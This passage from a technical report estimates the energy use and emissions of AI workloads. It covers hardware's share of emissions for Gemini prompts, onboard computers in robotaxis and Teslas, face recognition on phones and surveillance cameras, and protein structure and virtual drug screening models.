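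Elsworth and colleagues estimated hardware emissions per Gemini prompt using a life-cycle assessment of Google's AI hardware by Schneider and colleagues. A life-cycle assessment adds up emissions from raw materials to disposal. For the median prompt, hardware accounted for 0.010 grams and electricity for 0.023 grams, so hardware made up about 30% of the total. That electricity figure is market-based. With the location-based figure of about 0.083 grams, hardware's share drops to 11%.

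Google's figures imply about 42 grams of embodied emissions per kilowatt-hour. Applying that ratio to the opening example of 1 TWh shows how much the grid matters:

| Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Electricity (tonnes) | Hardware (tonnes) | Hardware's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50,000 | 42,000 | 46% |
| 370 | 370,000 | 42,000 | 10% |
| 700 | 700,000 | 42,000 | 6% |

On a clean grid, an estimate that leaves out the hardware would miss nearly half of the emissions. The ratio is only a guide, because it comes from one company's chips and does not include the buildings.

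In another life-cycle assessment, the French company Mistral AI reported in 2025 that a 400-token reply from its assistant produced 1.14 grams of emissions, according to Elsworth and colleagues. This is about 35 times Google's market-based total for a median prompt and 12 times its location-based total. The models, chips and answer lengths differ, so the comparison cannot show which service is cleaner.

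Under the GHG Protocol's rules, a company counts a server's embodied emissions, those from making it, in the year it buys the server rather than spreading them over time. Alphabet reported 9.0 million tonnes of emissions in 2025 for servers, buildings and other capital goods, including a small amount from the use of products it sold. That is three times its market-based emissions from purchased energy but 59% of its location-based emissions from purchased energy. The 9.0 million tonne figure is partly market-based, because Alphabet uses suppliers' market-based emissions where it has them.

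The 9.0 million tonnes come to 204 grams per kilowatt-hour used that year, about five times the ratio from the Gemini study. The broader scope explains part of the gap. The rest probably comes from growth, since a fast-growing company buys many machines that will do most of their work in later years. Axios attributes the 18% rise in Google's total emissions in 2025 largely to making AI hardware. Dividing a year's purchases by that year's computing therefore overstates embodied emissions while a company is growing, and will understate them once purchases fall and the old machines keep running.

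## Estimating the energy of computers in self-driving cars

A self-driving car runs its neural networks the whole time it drives, without waiting for user requests. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) deliver new readings many times a second, and the networks must locate the road, vehicles and pedestrians in these readings before the car can steer or brake. The computer draws much the same power at a red light as in moving traffic because it still has to monitor the crossing.

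According to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026), the company's robotaxis make every driving decision on board, within milliseconds. Their computers therefore cannot save energy by collecting work into large batches, as a chatbot server does, or cut emissions by postponing work until the grid is cleaner, as a data centre can. Waymo's latest system processes images from 13 cameras at once. Its computer has two halves that normally work together, and either can take over if the other fails.

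A car that runs ten networks on the images from ten cameras, 60 times a second, makes 21.6 million inferences in an hour. If the computer draws 840 watts, each inference uses 0.14 joules, and the computer uses about as much energy in one second as Google's median Gemini prompt does. Estimates for cars are therefore based on hours of driving instead of inferences.

### The MIT model

The best-known estimate for a worldwide fleet comes from Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2022), in *Data Centers on Wheels*, a study from MIT. Their model takes the earlier formula for devices (number × hours × power) and adds carbon intensity:

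G = α × N × P × Q × I

G is the fleet's emissions in tonnes a year, N the number of autonomous cars, P the average power of each computer in watts, Q the hours each car drives per day, and I the carbon intensity in grams per kilowatt-hour. The constant α, 3.65 × 10⁻⁷, converts the units. The model leaves out emissions from running the sensors, manufacturing the equipment, and developing and training the networks.

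The researchers gave each variable a range and drew a million random combinations.

| Variable | Values in the study | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cars | 1.2 billion vehicles, 20% to 95% of them autonomous | Vehicles on the road in 2015 |
| Computer power | Calculated for 8 to 16 cameras, 10 to 100 tasks and 30 or 60 images a second | Measurements of a test network |
| Hours driven | 0.79 a day, give or take 40% | American travel survey of 2017 |
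| Carbon intensity | About 471 g/kWh | World average for 2019 |

Computer power was the hardest to estimate because companies keep their driving software secret. As a substitute, the researchers built a network that processes each image once and then uses separate branches for tasks such as tracking objects. They measured its power and running time on an ordinary Nvidia graphics card and scaled the result to Nvidia's Drive Orin, a chip made for cars. With eight cameras, ten tasks and 60 images a second, and with 95% of vehicles autonomous, the fleet's average emissions came to about twice those of all data centres in 2018, which were 0.14 billion tonnes by the study's figures.

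The study's often-quoted limit of 1.2 kW per car is probably too high to keep the fleet's emissions below those of data centres. In 90% of the cases where the two were exactly equal, the cars' computers drew less than 1.2 kW. With the study's average values for driving time and carbon intensity, 1.14 billion cars would match data centre emissions at about 0.9 kW each. A rough calculation from the study's range of driving hours suggests that staying below that level of emissions in 90% of cases would require limiting each car's computer to about 0.7 kW.

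Sudhakar and colleagues also projected emissions from these computers to 2050. In their main scenario, autonomous cars reach 95% of the market by then, the computing workload doubles every three years and carbon intensity falls by 1.5% a year. To keep emissions at the level of data centres in 2018, the efficiency of driving computers would have to double every 1.1 years. Doubling every 1.4 years would hold them to 1% of the world's 2019 emissions. Across the ten chips that the researchers compared, efficiency had doubled only about every 2.8 years.

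Newer hardware fits the slower trend. *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives 320 trillion operations per second and 500 watts for Nvidia's Pegasus, a driving computer from 2018. NVIDIA (2025) lists up to 1,000 trillion operations per second and 350 watts for the Drive AGX Thor kit, and dates that generation to 2024. Operations per watt rose 4.5-fold in those six years, again doubling every 2.8 years.

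The projection is less convincing as a forecast of what cars will use. The study finds that if efficiency doubles every 2.8 years, even cutting carbon intensity by 12.9% a year would not keep emissions below the data centre level. That rate of cuts would lower the intensity to about 15 grams per kWh by 2050. Emitting 0.14 billion tonnes at that intensity would take more than 9,000 TWh a year, or about 14 kW for each of two billion cars. Such a computer would draw more power than the motor does in ordinary traffic, and a carmaker would have to simplify the software long before then.

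### Recalculating the billion-car example

The study's simplest example has one billion cars, each driving for an hour a day with an 840-watt computer:

1 billion × 0.84 kW × 365 hours = 307 TWh a year

The study equates this with the 0.14 billion tonnes emitted by data centres, which implies a carbon intensity of about 456 grams per kilowatt-hour, close to the world average at the time.

In the example, the cars match data centres in emissions but not in energy use. InsideEVs' *Autonomous Driving Tech Is Power-Hungry. Can Modern EVs Really Handle It?* reports that the cars would use as much energy as the world's data centres, but the study gives only 205 TWh for data centres in 2018. Emissions of 0.14 billion tonnes from 205 TWh would mean a carbon intensity of 683 grams per kilowatt-hour, far above the figure applied to the cars. If the same intensity were used for both, the billion cars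 would match the data centres of 2018 with computers drawing 562 watts each.

Data centres' electricity use has since grown, reaching about 485 TWh in 2025. The cars' 307 TWh would be 63% of that, and each car's computer would now have to draw 1.33 kW for the cars to match data centres.

The result is proportional to each input. For a cleaner grid, the table uses the European Union average of 242 grams from *Reusing Spare Vehicle Computing Capacity* (2026).

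| Fleet | Electricity per year | Emissions per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion cars, 840 W, 1 hour a day | 307 TWh | 140 million tonnes |
| The same on the EU grid | 307 TWh | 74 million tonnes |
| 1 billion cars, 200 W, 1 hour a day | 73 TWh | 33 million tonnes |
| 1 billion cars, 840 W, 10 hours a day | 3,066 TWh | 1,400 million tonnes |
| 100 million cars, 840 W, 10 hours a day | 307 TWh | 140 million tonnes |

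The fourth row is unrealistic because people would not need a billion cars if each one drove ten hours a day. The comparison in the last row is from Sudhakar and colleagues. In it, 100 million shared cars would use as much electricity for computing as a billion private ones, but manufacturers would build far fewer computers. Both fleets are a long way off. InsideEVs cites expectations of 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis by 2035. Three million robotaxis with 1 kW systems running 20 hours a day would use 22 TWh a year.

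### What driving computers draw today

Few companies publish the power draw of their driving computers, so most figures come from labels, suppliers and analysts. SemiAnalysis reports that the housing of Tesla's current computer (HW4 or AI4) is marked 16 volts and 10 amps, which works out to 160 watts. *From Smarter to Hungrier* (Peltonen, 2026) cites reports of 70 to 150 watts in normal driving for this computer and its predecessor. The robotaxi figures below come from InsideEVs, which took those for Waymo and Cruise from the analyst Sam Abuelsamid.

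| System | Power | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla HW4 | 160 W | Label on the computer |
| Nvidia Drive AGX Thor kit | 350 W | Manufacturer's specification |
| Waymo robotaxi | about 1,000 W | Analyst's estimate |
| Rivian robotaxi, planned | about 1,100 W | Company target |
| Cruise robotaxi, discontinued | 1,500–3,000 W | Analyst's estimate |

The rows do not all cover the same equipment. The Tesla and Nvidia figures are for the computer alone, while the Waymo estimate appears to include the sensors. Sensors can draw more power than the computer. In a laboratory set-up that Peltonen measured, the computer drew only 35 of the system's 108 watts. But that computer was just saving sensor data and ran no neural networks, so the measurement is weak evidence of how power is split in a robotaxi.

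Waymo's disclosures cover only part of its system. According to ServeTheHome, the company's new sensor-processing chip draws less than 75 watts at most, and SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* reports that each car has two. If the 1 kW estimate is right, other processors and the sensors use at least 850 watts.

Some published power figures for car computers are also wrong. InsideEVs gives the power range of Nvidia's Thor chip as 40 to 130 kilowatts. The unit should be watts, since Nvidia states that the robotics version of the chip runs on at most 130 watts.

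The study's 840 watts is thus reasonable for a robotaxi, but five times too high for the computer in a current Tesla. The difference matters because Tesla intends its cars to drive without human supervision on the smaller computer. At 160 watts, the billion cars would use 58 TWh instead of 307 TWh. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that AI4 is enough to make a car much safer than a human driver, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla’s powerful new AI5 chip*. He made a similar claim about the earlier HW3, but Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) reports that he has since admitted it cannot drive unsupervised.

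Tesla's next chip, AI5, could raise the figure sharply. In 2024 the company expected it to draw up to 800 watts, as Not Tesla App's *Tesla Officially Announces FSD Hardware 5.0* reports, but Tesla now plans to put the chip in robots and computing clusters first. Robotaxi developers are working to reduce power use. Early self-driving prototypes needed close to 2,500 watts, according to Robohub, and a Lucid executive told InsideEVs that the industry is now aiming for 500. Karaman considers 1,000 watts a reasonable goal for the next three to five years.

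### Today's total and the training clusters

We can estimate the energy that Waymo's onboard systems use from the distance its cars drive. They drive about 50 million autonomous miles a quarter, according to *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026). At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, including stops, that is 13 million hours a year, so if each car's system draws 1 kW, the fleet would use 13 GWh a year. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 cars, so each would drive for about nine hours a day. If the systems also stayed on while cars waited for passengers, and ran for 20 hours a day in total, they would use 29 GWh a year.

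Other robotaxis add little to the estimate. InsideEVs counts fewer than 7,000 in the United States and China, including Waymo's, and their computers would use at most 51 GWh a year if each drew 1 kW for 20 hours a day. Waymo drives seven times as many miles a week as Tesla's robotaxis, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026), so at 160 watts each, Tesla's computers would use less than 1 GWh a year.

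The computers in privately owned Teslas use more because there are so many of them. Electrek reports "millions" of owners with HW4 cars but gives no exact number. At 160 watts and the American average of 0.79 hours of driving a day, the computers in each million cars would use 46 GWh a year. Assuming four million cars, the total would be 185 GWh, or 81 GWh at 70 watts. These cars still need a driver's attention, and the calculation assumes that the computer uses the same power whether or not the self-driving features are on.

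Together, robotaxis and HW4 Teslas would use between 0.1 and 0.25 TWh a year, less than a thousandth of the 307 TWh in the billion-car example. This total excludes older Teslas and the driver-assistance computers in other carmakers' cars.

Tesla's training cluster probably uses several times as much energy as the computers in the cars. In 2024, Musk said that the Texas cluster would need about 130 MW for power and cooling that year and more than 500 MW within about 18 months, according to Teslarati. Drawing 130 MW all year, the cluster would use 1.14 TWh, which is 6 to 14 times the estimate for the four million cars. Even at half that load, it would use three times the higher estimate. At 500 MW, it would use 4.4 TWh. The comparison is rough because Musk was describing plans and some of the computing may serve Tesla's robots.

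Tesla would need 25 million HW4 cars on the road for their computers to use as much electricity in a year as a 130 MW cluster. With 800-watt computers, it would need only five million.

A training cluster would need fewer than about 2,200 H100 chips to use less energy than the computers in Waymo's cars. This assumes the higher estimate of 29 GWh a year for the cars, equal to a constant 3.3 MW, and the 1.53 kW per chip used in the earlier training example. A company that trains large driving models and tests them in simulation probably uses more than that. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. At nine hours a day, the computers in 20,000 cars would use about 67 GWh a year, as much as a cluster of 5,000 H100s.

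Research on self-driving cars therefore probably does not use much less energy than deployment at present. This could change even if the technology stays the same, since a developer can put the same software in ten times as many cars without training it ten times.

### Computing compared with moving the car

A driving computer usually uses much less energy than the motor. Peltonen compares it with an electric car that uses 15 to 20 kWh per 100 km: an extra 100 watts adds less than 1%, and an extra 1,000 watts adds about 5%. These percentages hold at motorway speed. The computer uses energy by the hour and the motor mostly by the kilometre, so the computer's share rises as the car slows down:

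computing energy per 100 km = 100 × power in kW ÷ speed in km/h

The table compares the result with a car that uses 17.5 kWh per 100 km for driving. Actual consumption also varies with speed and weather.

| Power of the system | At 100 km/h | At 50 km/h | At 24 km/h (15 mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 W | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 500 W | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 1,000 W | 6% | 11% | 24% |

The computer and sensors could increase a robotaxi's energy use in city traffic by about a quarter, while a small computer would barely change a private car's energy use. Operators earn nothing from a robotaxi while it charges, so they have a commercial reason to reduce this load.

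The equipment can also increase a car's drag. A robotaxi version of the Hyundai Ioniq 5, built for the company Motional, had an official range of 168 miles, compared with 303 for a consumer version. InsideEVs attributes the difference to the sensors and computers, and notes elsewhere that older lidar units caused drag. An estimate that only adds the computer's wattage to an ordinary car's consumption would leave out the added drag.

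### Smoother driving, extra travel and empty trips

Automation can change how efficiently cars drive and how far people travel, and either change could affect energy use more than the computers do. Moving a billion electric cars for an hour a day at 50 km/h would take about 3,190 TWh a year, roughly ten times the 307 TWh their computers would use. If smoother driving reduced the energy needed to move the cars by 10%, the savings would offset the computers' energy use.

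Automation itself could save energy mainly through smoother driving. Researchers at the University of Michigan simulated self-driving Ford Fusions with different computers and engines to compare this saving with the energy and emissions of the equipment. According to Robohub, lead author Greg Keoleian expected a trade-off but was surprised at how significant it was. For the billion-car fleet, smoother driving would have to save about 10% to offset an 840-watt computer but only 2% to offset a 160-watt one.

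Sudhakar and colleagues collected forecasts of how self-driving cars will change travel, which range from 35% less driving to 40% more. People may travel more if they can work or rest on the way, and those who cannot drive would gain access to a car. Sharing cars could reduce driving, and MIT News' *Computers that power self-driving cars could be a huge driver* adds that better routes could shorten journeys. For their own projection to 2050, the researchers assumed that new users alone would increase travel by 14%. In the billion-car fleet, that increase would add about 450 TWh for moving the cars, more than all their computers use. Karaman told InsideEVs that the overall effect is "still sort of anyone's guess".

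Empty trips are the only indirect effect that a regulator already measures. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses data from the California Public Utilities Commission for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state, 47.9% of those miles without a rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. The total distance rose by 18% while the number of rides fell by 3%.

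At that rate, a car drives 1.92 miles for every mile with a passenger, so the motor and the computer each use nearly twice as much energy per useful mile. The share of empty miles may fall again. Hubbard suggests it may have risen because the fleet grew faster than demand, cars were preparing for new service areas, and a pause in motorway driving left them badly distributed. But privately owned cars would also add empty miles if they parked themselves or returned home without their owners.

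Some of the benefits credited to self-driving cars come from the cars being electric. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an environmental gain if automation leads people to switch to electric cars sooner, and notes that shared robotaxis could reduce the number of cars manufacturers build. An electric car with a human driver would avoid the same exhaust emissions without the extra computing, so the gain from switching should be attributed to automation only when the switch would not have happened otherwise.

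Waymo estimates that its service avoids 161 grams of emissions per passenger-mile. The onboard system offsets only part of such a saving, because it uses 85 Wh per passenger-mile, which causes about 31 grams of emissions on the average American grid. This assumes a power draw of 1 kW, a speed of 15 miles an hour, the California share of empty miles and Waymo's figure of 1.5 passengers per trip. The net saving depends far more on how people would have travelled without Waymo. A ride that replaces a trip in a petrol car can save emissions, while one that replaces a walk or a bus journey adds them. About 36% of San Francisco riders in Waymo's survey had used the service to connect to public transport, but this does not show how many other rides replaced public transport.

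## Estimating the energy of face recognition

A phone runs face recognition for a moment when its owner picks it up, while a security camera may run similar software day and night. So estimates of the energy they use can differ by a factor of thousands, even with the same energy per face.

### From picture to match

Face recognition usually takes three steps. First, a detection network scans the picture for faces. A second network then turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, that is similar for photographs of the same person. Finally, the software compares the template with one stored template (verification, as when unlocking a phone) or with a whole database (identification, as in a police search).

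Detection has to run on every picture, even an empty one, while the second network runs once per face. Suppose detection takes 10 billion operations per picture and the second network takes 12 billion to compute a template. If a camera captures one face in every hundred pictures, detection takes 1,000 billion operations for each template. In a crowd with 20 faces per picture, the templates take 24 times as many operations as detection.

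Comparing two templates takes almost no energy, but searching a large database can take more energy than making the template. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), timed commercial software on a single core of an Intel server processor. It did not measure energy, so the energy figures below assume 15 watts for the core and its share of the server.

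| Software | Making a template | Searching 12 million faces |
|---|---|---|
| Rank One 010 | 0.20 s (3 J) | 0.71 s (11 J) |
| Paravision 007 | 0.70 s (11 J) | 4.3 s (64 J) |
| Innovatrics 006 | 0.82 s (12 J) | 0.009 s (0.1 J) |
| Remark AI 000 | 0.65 s (10 J) | 91 s (1,370 J) |

Paravision's software takes about 0.35 microseconds to compare a face with a stored one, a two-millionth of the time needed to make a template. Innovatrics' software searches faster, but it first spent 3.9 hours organising 1.6 million templates, compared with 48 seconds for Paravision's. On a database of that size, it saves about 0.55 seconds per search, which makes up for the extra preparation time after roughly 25,000 searches.

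Each company uses its own template format, so an operator who changes supplier has to reprocess every stored photograph. Reprocessing 12 million photographs at 0.70 seconds each would use 35 kWh.

NIST's times are a poor guide to speed on newer hardware, because the test allowed neither parallel processing nor graphics chips. Some of the software also may not have used the processor's fastest instructions. The vendor Trueface lists times of 0.17 to 6 milliseconds per face for its own networks.

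### Energy per face

The number of operations per face varies by a factor of almost 80 among the four networks below. The counts come from *FaceLiVT* (2025) for EdgeFace and from *FaceLiVTv2* (2026) for the other three. The hit rate is the share of searches in a difficult test that ranked the right person first.

| Network | Operations per face | Hit rate | Estimated energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeFace (reduced version) | 154 million | not given | 0.01 J |
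| MobileFaceNet | 440 million | 42% | 0.03 J |
| ResNet-34 | 8 billion | 56% | 0.57 J |
| ResNet-50 | 12 billion | 61% | 0.86 J |

The energy column is calculated from operation counts. *LFFD* (2019), which introduced a small face detector, reports that the detector ran at 140 billion operations per second on a Jetson TX2, an Nvidia board for embedded devices. At that speed, ResNet-50 takes 86 milliseconds, which at an assumed 10 watts uses 0.86 joules. A competing detector ran at only 40 billion operations per second on the same board, so an estimate based on operations alone could easily be wrong by a factor of three or four.

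Energy measurements for face recognition are scarce. *It All Matters* (2018) surveyed systems that recognise emotions in faces and found that none of their developers had reported power use or running time. *Realtime Facial Expression Recognition* (2024) measured the power used for this task on several small devices, including the research chip Loihi. Loihi drew 26.3 milliwatts in total, of which computing accounted for 2.3 milliwatts, so an energy figure that covers only the computing would miss more than 90% of the chip's consumption.

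### Phones and cameras compared

The following two cases use round numbers for illustration. In the first, five billion people each unlock a phone 50 times a day, at 1 joule per unlock. In the second, a billion cameras each run a 10-watt processor continuously.

5 billion × 50 × 1 J × 365 days = 25 GWh a year

1 billion × 10 W × 8,760 hours = 88 TWh a year

The cameras use about 3,500 times as much energy as the phones, although there are only a fifth as many. One camera processor uses as much energy in five seconds as one phone uses for face recognition in a day.

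Better figures for the phones would hardly change the comparison. At MobileFaceNet's 0.03 joules per unlock, the phones would use 0.8 GWh a year. A high estimate can start from the NIST test, where most templates took 0.2 to 0.9 seconds to make on a server chip. ROC (2020), the company behind the Rank One software, says that phone processors take roughly three times as long, so a phone would need up to 2.7 seconds. Assuming the phone draws 2 watts, each unlock would use 5.4 joules. All the phones together would then use 137 GWh a year, still less than a six-hundredth of the cameras' total.

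The 10-watt figure is also an assumption, and it affects the estimate much more. At 2 watts per processor, the billion cameras would use 17.5 TWh. Neither figure includes the rest of the camera, such as the image sensor and night-time lighting, which would use electricity even without face recognition.

Energy per match is a misleading unit for an always-on camera, because its total energy use depends on how long it runs. A processor that uses 240 Wh a day averages 0.24 Wh per face if the camera captures 1,000 faces that day, but 24 Wh per face if it captures ten.

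### Processing fewer pictures

A camera doesn't need to analyse every picture. *Media Query Processing For The Internet-of-Things* (2016) describes a test in offices at University College London, where cameras took five pictures a second and sent a query to a server only when the scene had changed enough.

The saving depends on how much power the processor draws while it waits. The table assumes that the processor draws 2 watts on standby and 10 watts when analysing 30 pictures a second, and that there is movement in the scene 10% of the time.

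| What the camera analyses | Average power | A billion cameras, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every picture | 10 W | 88 TWh |
| 5 pictures a second | 3.3 W | 29 TWh |
| Every picture, only during movement | 2.8 W | 25 TWh |
| 5 pictures a second, only during movement | 2.1 W | 19 TWh |
| Nothing (standby) | 2 W | 17.5 TWh |

Combining the two methods cuts the number of pictures by a factor of 60 but energy use by a factor of less than five. After that, only lowering standby power can save much more energy. *Analyse or Transmit* (2021) includes this limit in its model of battery-powered cameras, which use a fixed amount of energy at each step even when the system needs no picture.

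Choosing which pictures to process matters even more when identifying people in video. *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025), NIST's latest video test, allowed software up to 1.5 seconds of one processor core's time for each person in each picture. Software that used the full allowance would need 45 cores to keep up with one person filmed at 30 pictures a second. Software can avoid most of this work by following the person through the video and making templates only from the clearest pictures. But if it loses track, it may search the database several times for the same person.

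### On the camera or on a server

A camera can send its video to a server for analysis instead of analysing it on the device. If it streams at 2 megabits per second, it sends 21.6 GB a day. An always-on 10-watt processor in the camera would use 240 Wh a day, so sending the video saves energy only if the network and server together use less than about 11 Wh per gigabyte. For the processor that averages 2.8 watts, the limit is about 3 Wh per gigabyte.

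Published figures for network energy are far above or far below that limit. *Evaluating Device-First Continuum AI (DFC-AI) for Autonomous Operations in the Energy Sector* (2025) uses 0.6 Wh per gigabyte, while *Quantifying Energy and Cost Benefits of Hybrid Edge Cloud* (2025) assumes 700 Wh, over 1,000 times as much. Neither study measured its figure. The higher one cannot be right for continuous video, because a billion cameras would then need about 5,500 TWh a year for transmission, more than ten times what all data centres used in 2025. The same study assumes another 1,500 Wh per gigabyte for processing on the server, which would be 1.35 kW per camera, more than an H100 chip and its share of a server draw at full power.

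Network equipment uses much of its power whether or not anyone sends data. *Sweet Streams are Made of This* (2022), a study of online video, therefore models network power as a fixed part plus a part that rises with the data rate. Dividing a network's total energy by its traffic includes the fixed part and gives a high figure per gigabyte, but one more camera may add little to the network's energy use. If the operator already sends the video to a central recorder, analysing it there adds almost no network energy.

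The first of the two 2025 studies reports that analyzing worker-safety video on the device instead of in the cloud cuts energy use from 54.7 to 1.5 Wh a day. The lower figure is an average of only 0.06 watts. A 10-watt processor left on all day would use over four times as much energy as the cloud version, so the 97% saving can apply only to a device that draws very little power or sleeps between pictures.

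Servers have the advantage that they can process faces from many cameras together. According to Trueface's figures, processing 16 faces together cuts the time per face for one of its networks from 2.2 to 0.69 milliseconds, but a single camera rarely has 16 faces waiting.

Operators can also split the work, with the camera making the template and a server searching the database. The largest templates in the table of NIST results take about 4 kilobytes, so sending one uses far less data than a 2-megabyte picture. Templates of that size for 10,000 people would take 41 megabytes and could fit on the camera, but templates for 12 million people would take 49 gigabytes.

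### How many cameras run face recognition

A billion cameras is a plausible world total, but the public evidence for it is weak. ABI Research's *Commercial Video Analytics Market Sizing and Expectations* forecasts 148 million in North America and 128 million in Europe in 2030, and puts the vast majority of the world's cameras in China. ABI bases its forecasts on its own earlier data and on interviews with manufacturers and service providers, according to its *Video Surveillance Camera Installed Base* (2023). An older count by the research firm IHS, reported in IPVM's *IHS Reports 245 Million Security Cameras Are Installed Worldwide*, was based on a decade of shipment records. Only about a fifth of the cameras were network cameras at that time.

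The share of cameras that run face recognition is even less certain. Camius' *AI and IP Security Camera Statistics You Should Know in 2025*, a camera seller's blog post, states that more than 60% of new cameras have AI analytics. That figure excludes cameras already in place, and "analytics" can mean counting cars or detecting movement. Memoori's *Video Surveillance Market Research 2025 Synopsis* (2025) refers only to a "significant percentage" of shipments, and ABI Research's *Verticalization Is Key to Video Analytics Expansion* describes the industry as slow to adopt analytics. Transforma Insights cites an index in which at least 75 of 176 countries use AI surveillance, but that count doesn't reflect how many such cameras each country has.

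The 88 TWh is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of current use. If 1% of a billion cameras ran face recognition on 10-watt processors, they would use 0.88 TWh a year. Even at 10%, the cameras would use about 350 times as much energy as the phones.

### Compared with training the network

Training a face recognition network takes little energy compared with training a language model. Eight accelerators running for four days would use 1.2 MWh, assuming the 1.53 kW per chip from the earlier training example. Counting operations gives a lower estimate. If a ResNet-50 network goes through 100 million photographs 20 times, and training takes three times as many operations per photograph as inference, the total is 7.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 at 25% utilisation would take 81 hours and use 0.12 MWh.

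Research takes more than one training run. If all the experiments together used 100 times the higher figure, or 118 MWh, the phones would reach the break-even point in about 41 hours and the billion cameras in 42 seconds. Face recognition thus supports the claim that research uses only a small part of the energy, provided one network serves many devices. Grother and colleagues note that suppliers rarely retrain their software on a customer's photographs, so one round of research can serve every customer.

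Biometric Update's *TrueFace jumps into top ten in genuine face biometric template matching time* reports that NIST had tested 199 algorithms for one-to-one matching. If each had taken 118 MWh to develop, the industry's research would have used 23 GWh. That is nearly as much as five billion phones use in a year of unlocking, but less than 0.03% of the cameras' yearly total. A company that used 118 MWh on research for just 100 cameras of its own would have to run them continuously for more than 13 years to reach the break-even point.

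## Estimating the energy of drug discovery models

Far fewer people use drug discovery models than phones or cameras, but one chemist can request a million predictions. Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein in the body and change what the protein does. To find a new drug, researchers try to work out the protein's shape and then look for molecules that fit it.

### What the models calculate

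A protein is a chain of units called residues that folds into a particular shape. Structure models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predict the shape from the order of the residues. They usually rely on a search of large databases for related proteins, whose similarities and differences help reveal the shape. Scoring models estimate how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, and generators propose new molecules. Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025) introduced *Boltz-2*, an open model that predicts both shape and binding strength, and connected it to a separate generator.

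The multiplier is the number of proteins or molecules processed:

energy = proteins × energy per structure + molecules × energy per score

The number of patients who take a drug doesn't affect how much energy a model uses to help discover it. A widely used drug needs no more predictions than a rarely used one, and most of the molecules that a model scores never become drugs.

### Training a structure model

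*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives enough detail to estimate the training energy of AlphaFold 2. Training used 128 Google TPU v3 cores for about a week, then for about four more days on longer pieces of protein. Each chip has two cores, so the run took 16,900 chip-hours. At an assumed 300 watts per chip, including its share of the server, and a PUE of 1.1, the run used 5.6 MWh.

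The estimate for OpenFold, an open version of the same model, is higher. NVIDIA reports that training it took over eight days on 128 A100 GPUs, or about 24,600 chip-hours. At an assumed 800 watts per chip and a PUE of 1.2, that is 24 MWh. The 123 GWh language model run in the earlier example used about 5,000 times as much energy as the OpenFold run and 22,000 times as much as the original model's run.

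AlphaFold's developers trained an initial model, used it to predict the structures of 355,993 proteins, and added the best predictions to the training data for five final models. If all six models took the full 11 days, training used about 33 MWh. The predictions would have taken roughly another 6,000 GPU-hours at one minute each.

The paper does not give the computing time for earlier experiments. If they used as much energy as 100 OpenFold runs, which is a generous allowance, the research stage would total 2.4 GWh. Smaller models use far less energy. *Generative Modeling of Full-Atom Protein Conformations using Latent Diffusion on Graph Embeddings* describes a network that trained in 2.8 hours on one H100. The paper's method gives an estimate of about 2 kWh for such a run, including the GPU and the building's overhead but not the rest of the server.

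### Energy per structure

The choice of software affects energy use more than the choice of model. In *Highly efficient protein structure prediction on NVIDIA RTX Blackwell and Grace-Hopper*, Didi, Sohani and colleagues timed several programs on 20 difficult proteins. The energy column assumes that a GPU draws 1 kW, including its share of the server and building. Calculations in the rest of this section use the same figure unless they give another.

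| Software | Average time per protein | Estimated energy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, original software | 2,093 s | 581 Wh |
| ColabFold | 45 s | 12 Wh |
| Boltz-2 | 17 s | 4.7 Wh |
| OpenFold, accelerated | 16 s | 4.4 Wh |

Accuracy was similar in all four cases. In the original AlphaFold software, the database search took 94% of the time and ran on ordinary processors. An estimate that covers only the neural network would leave out most of the running time, although 1 kW is probably too high for the search's power use.

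Longer proteins take disproportionately more energy. According to Jumper and colleagues, AlphaFold 2 took 1.1 minutes on one GPU for a protein with 384 residues but 2.1 hours for one with 2,500, which is 115 times as long for 6.5 times the length. The increase is smaller in newer software. NVIDIA's *Performance in OpenFold3 NIM* gives 2.9 seconds for 186 residues and 73 seconds for 1,869. Estimating the energy for a large collection of proteins requires knowing their distribution of lengths, since a few very long proteins can take up much of the computing time.

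Predicting how two proteins fit together also takes more energy. NVIDIA's *High-Throughput Structure Prediction with BioNeMo Inference Runtime* estimates that a million pairs take 21 MWh (21 Wh per pair) with the company's own software and 64 MWh (64 Wh per pair) with the public version of Boltz-2. These figures are based on a test of 1,000 pairs and the maximum power of a whole server. They exclude the database search and the building's overhead. Other set-ups are much slower. *SpatialPPIv2* reports an average of 23 minutes per pair for AlphaFold 3 and 96 minutes for AlphaFold 2 on the same machine.

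### Screening a billion molecules

In a virtual screen, a model scores every molecule in a library against one protein. If each score takes 20 seconds on one accelerator, a billion molecules use:

1 billion × 20 s × 1 kW ÷ 3,600 s per hour = 5.6 GWh

That would cause about 2,060 tonnes of emissions at the American average carbon intensity and 320 tonnes at the French average, before adding embodied emissions.

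The 20 seconds is close to the published time for Boltz-2. Drug Discovery and Development gives about 18 seconds on a single GPU, which would lower the total to 5 GWh. R&D World specifies a consumer GPU, and a computer with one might draw only 500 watts, which would halve that total to 2.5 GWh. The database search adds almost no energy because it needs to run only once, as every molecule in the screen is tested against the same protein.

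A fast first filter that passes the most promising molecules to the slower model reduces the total much further. The table uses an assumed filtering time of 0.1 seconds per molecule, also at 1 kW.

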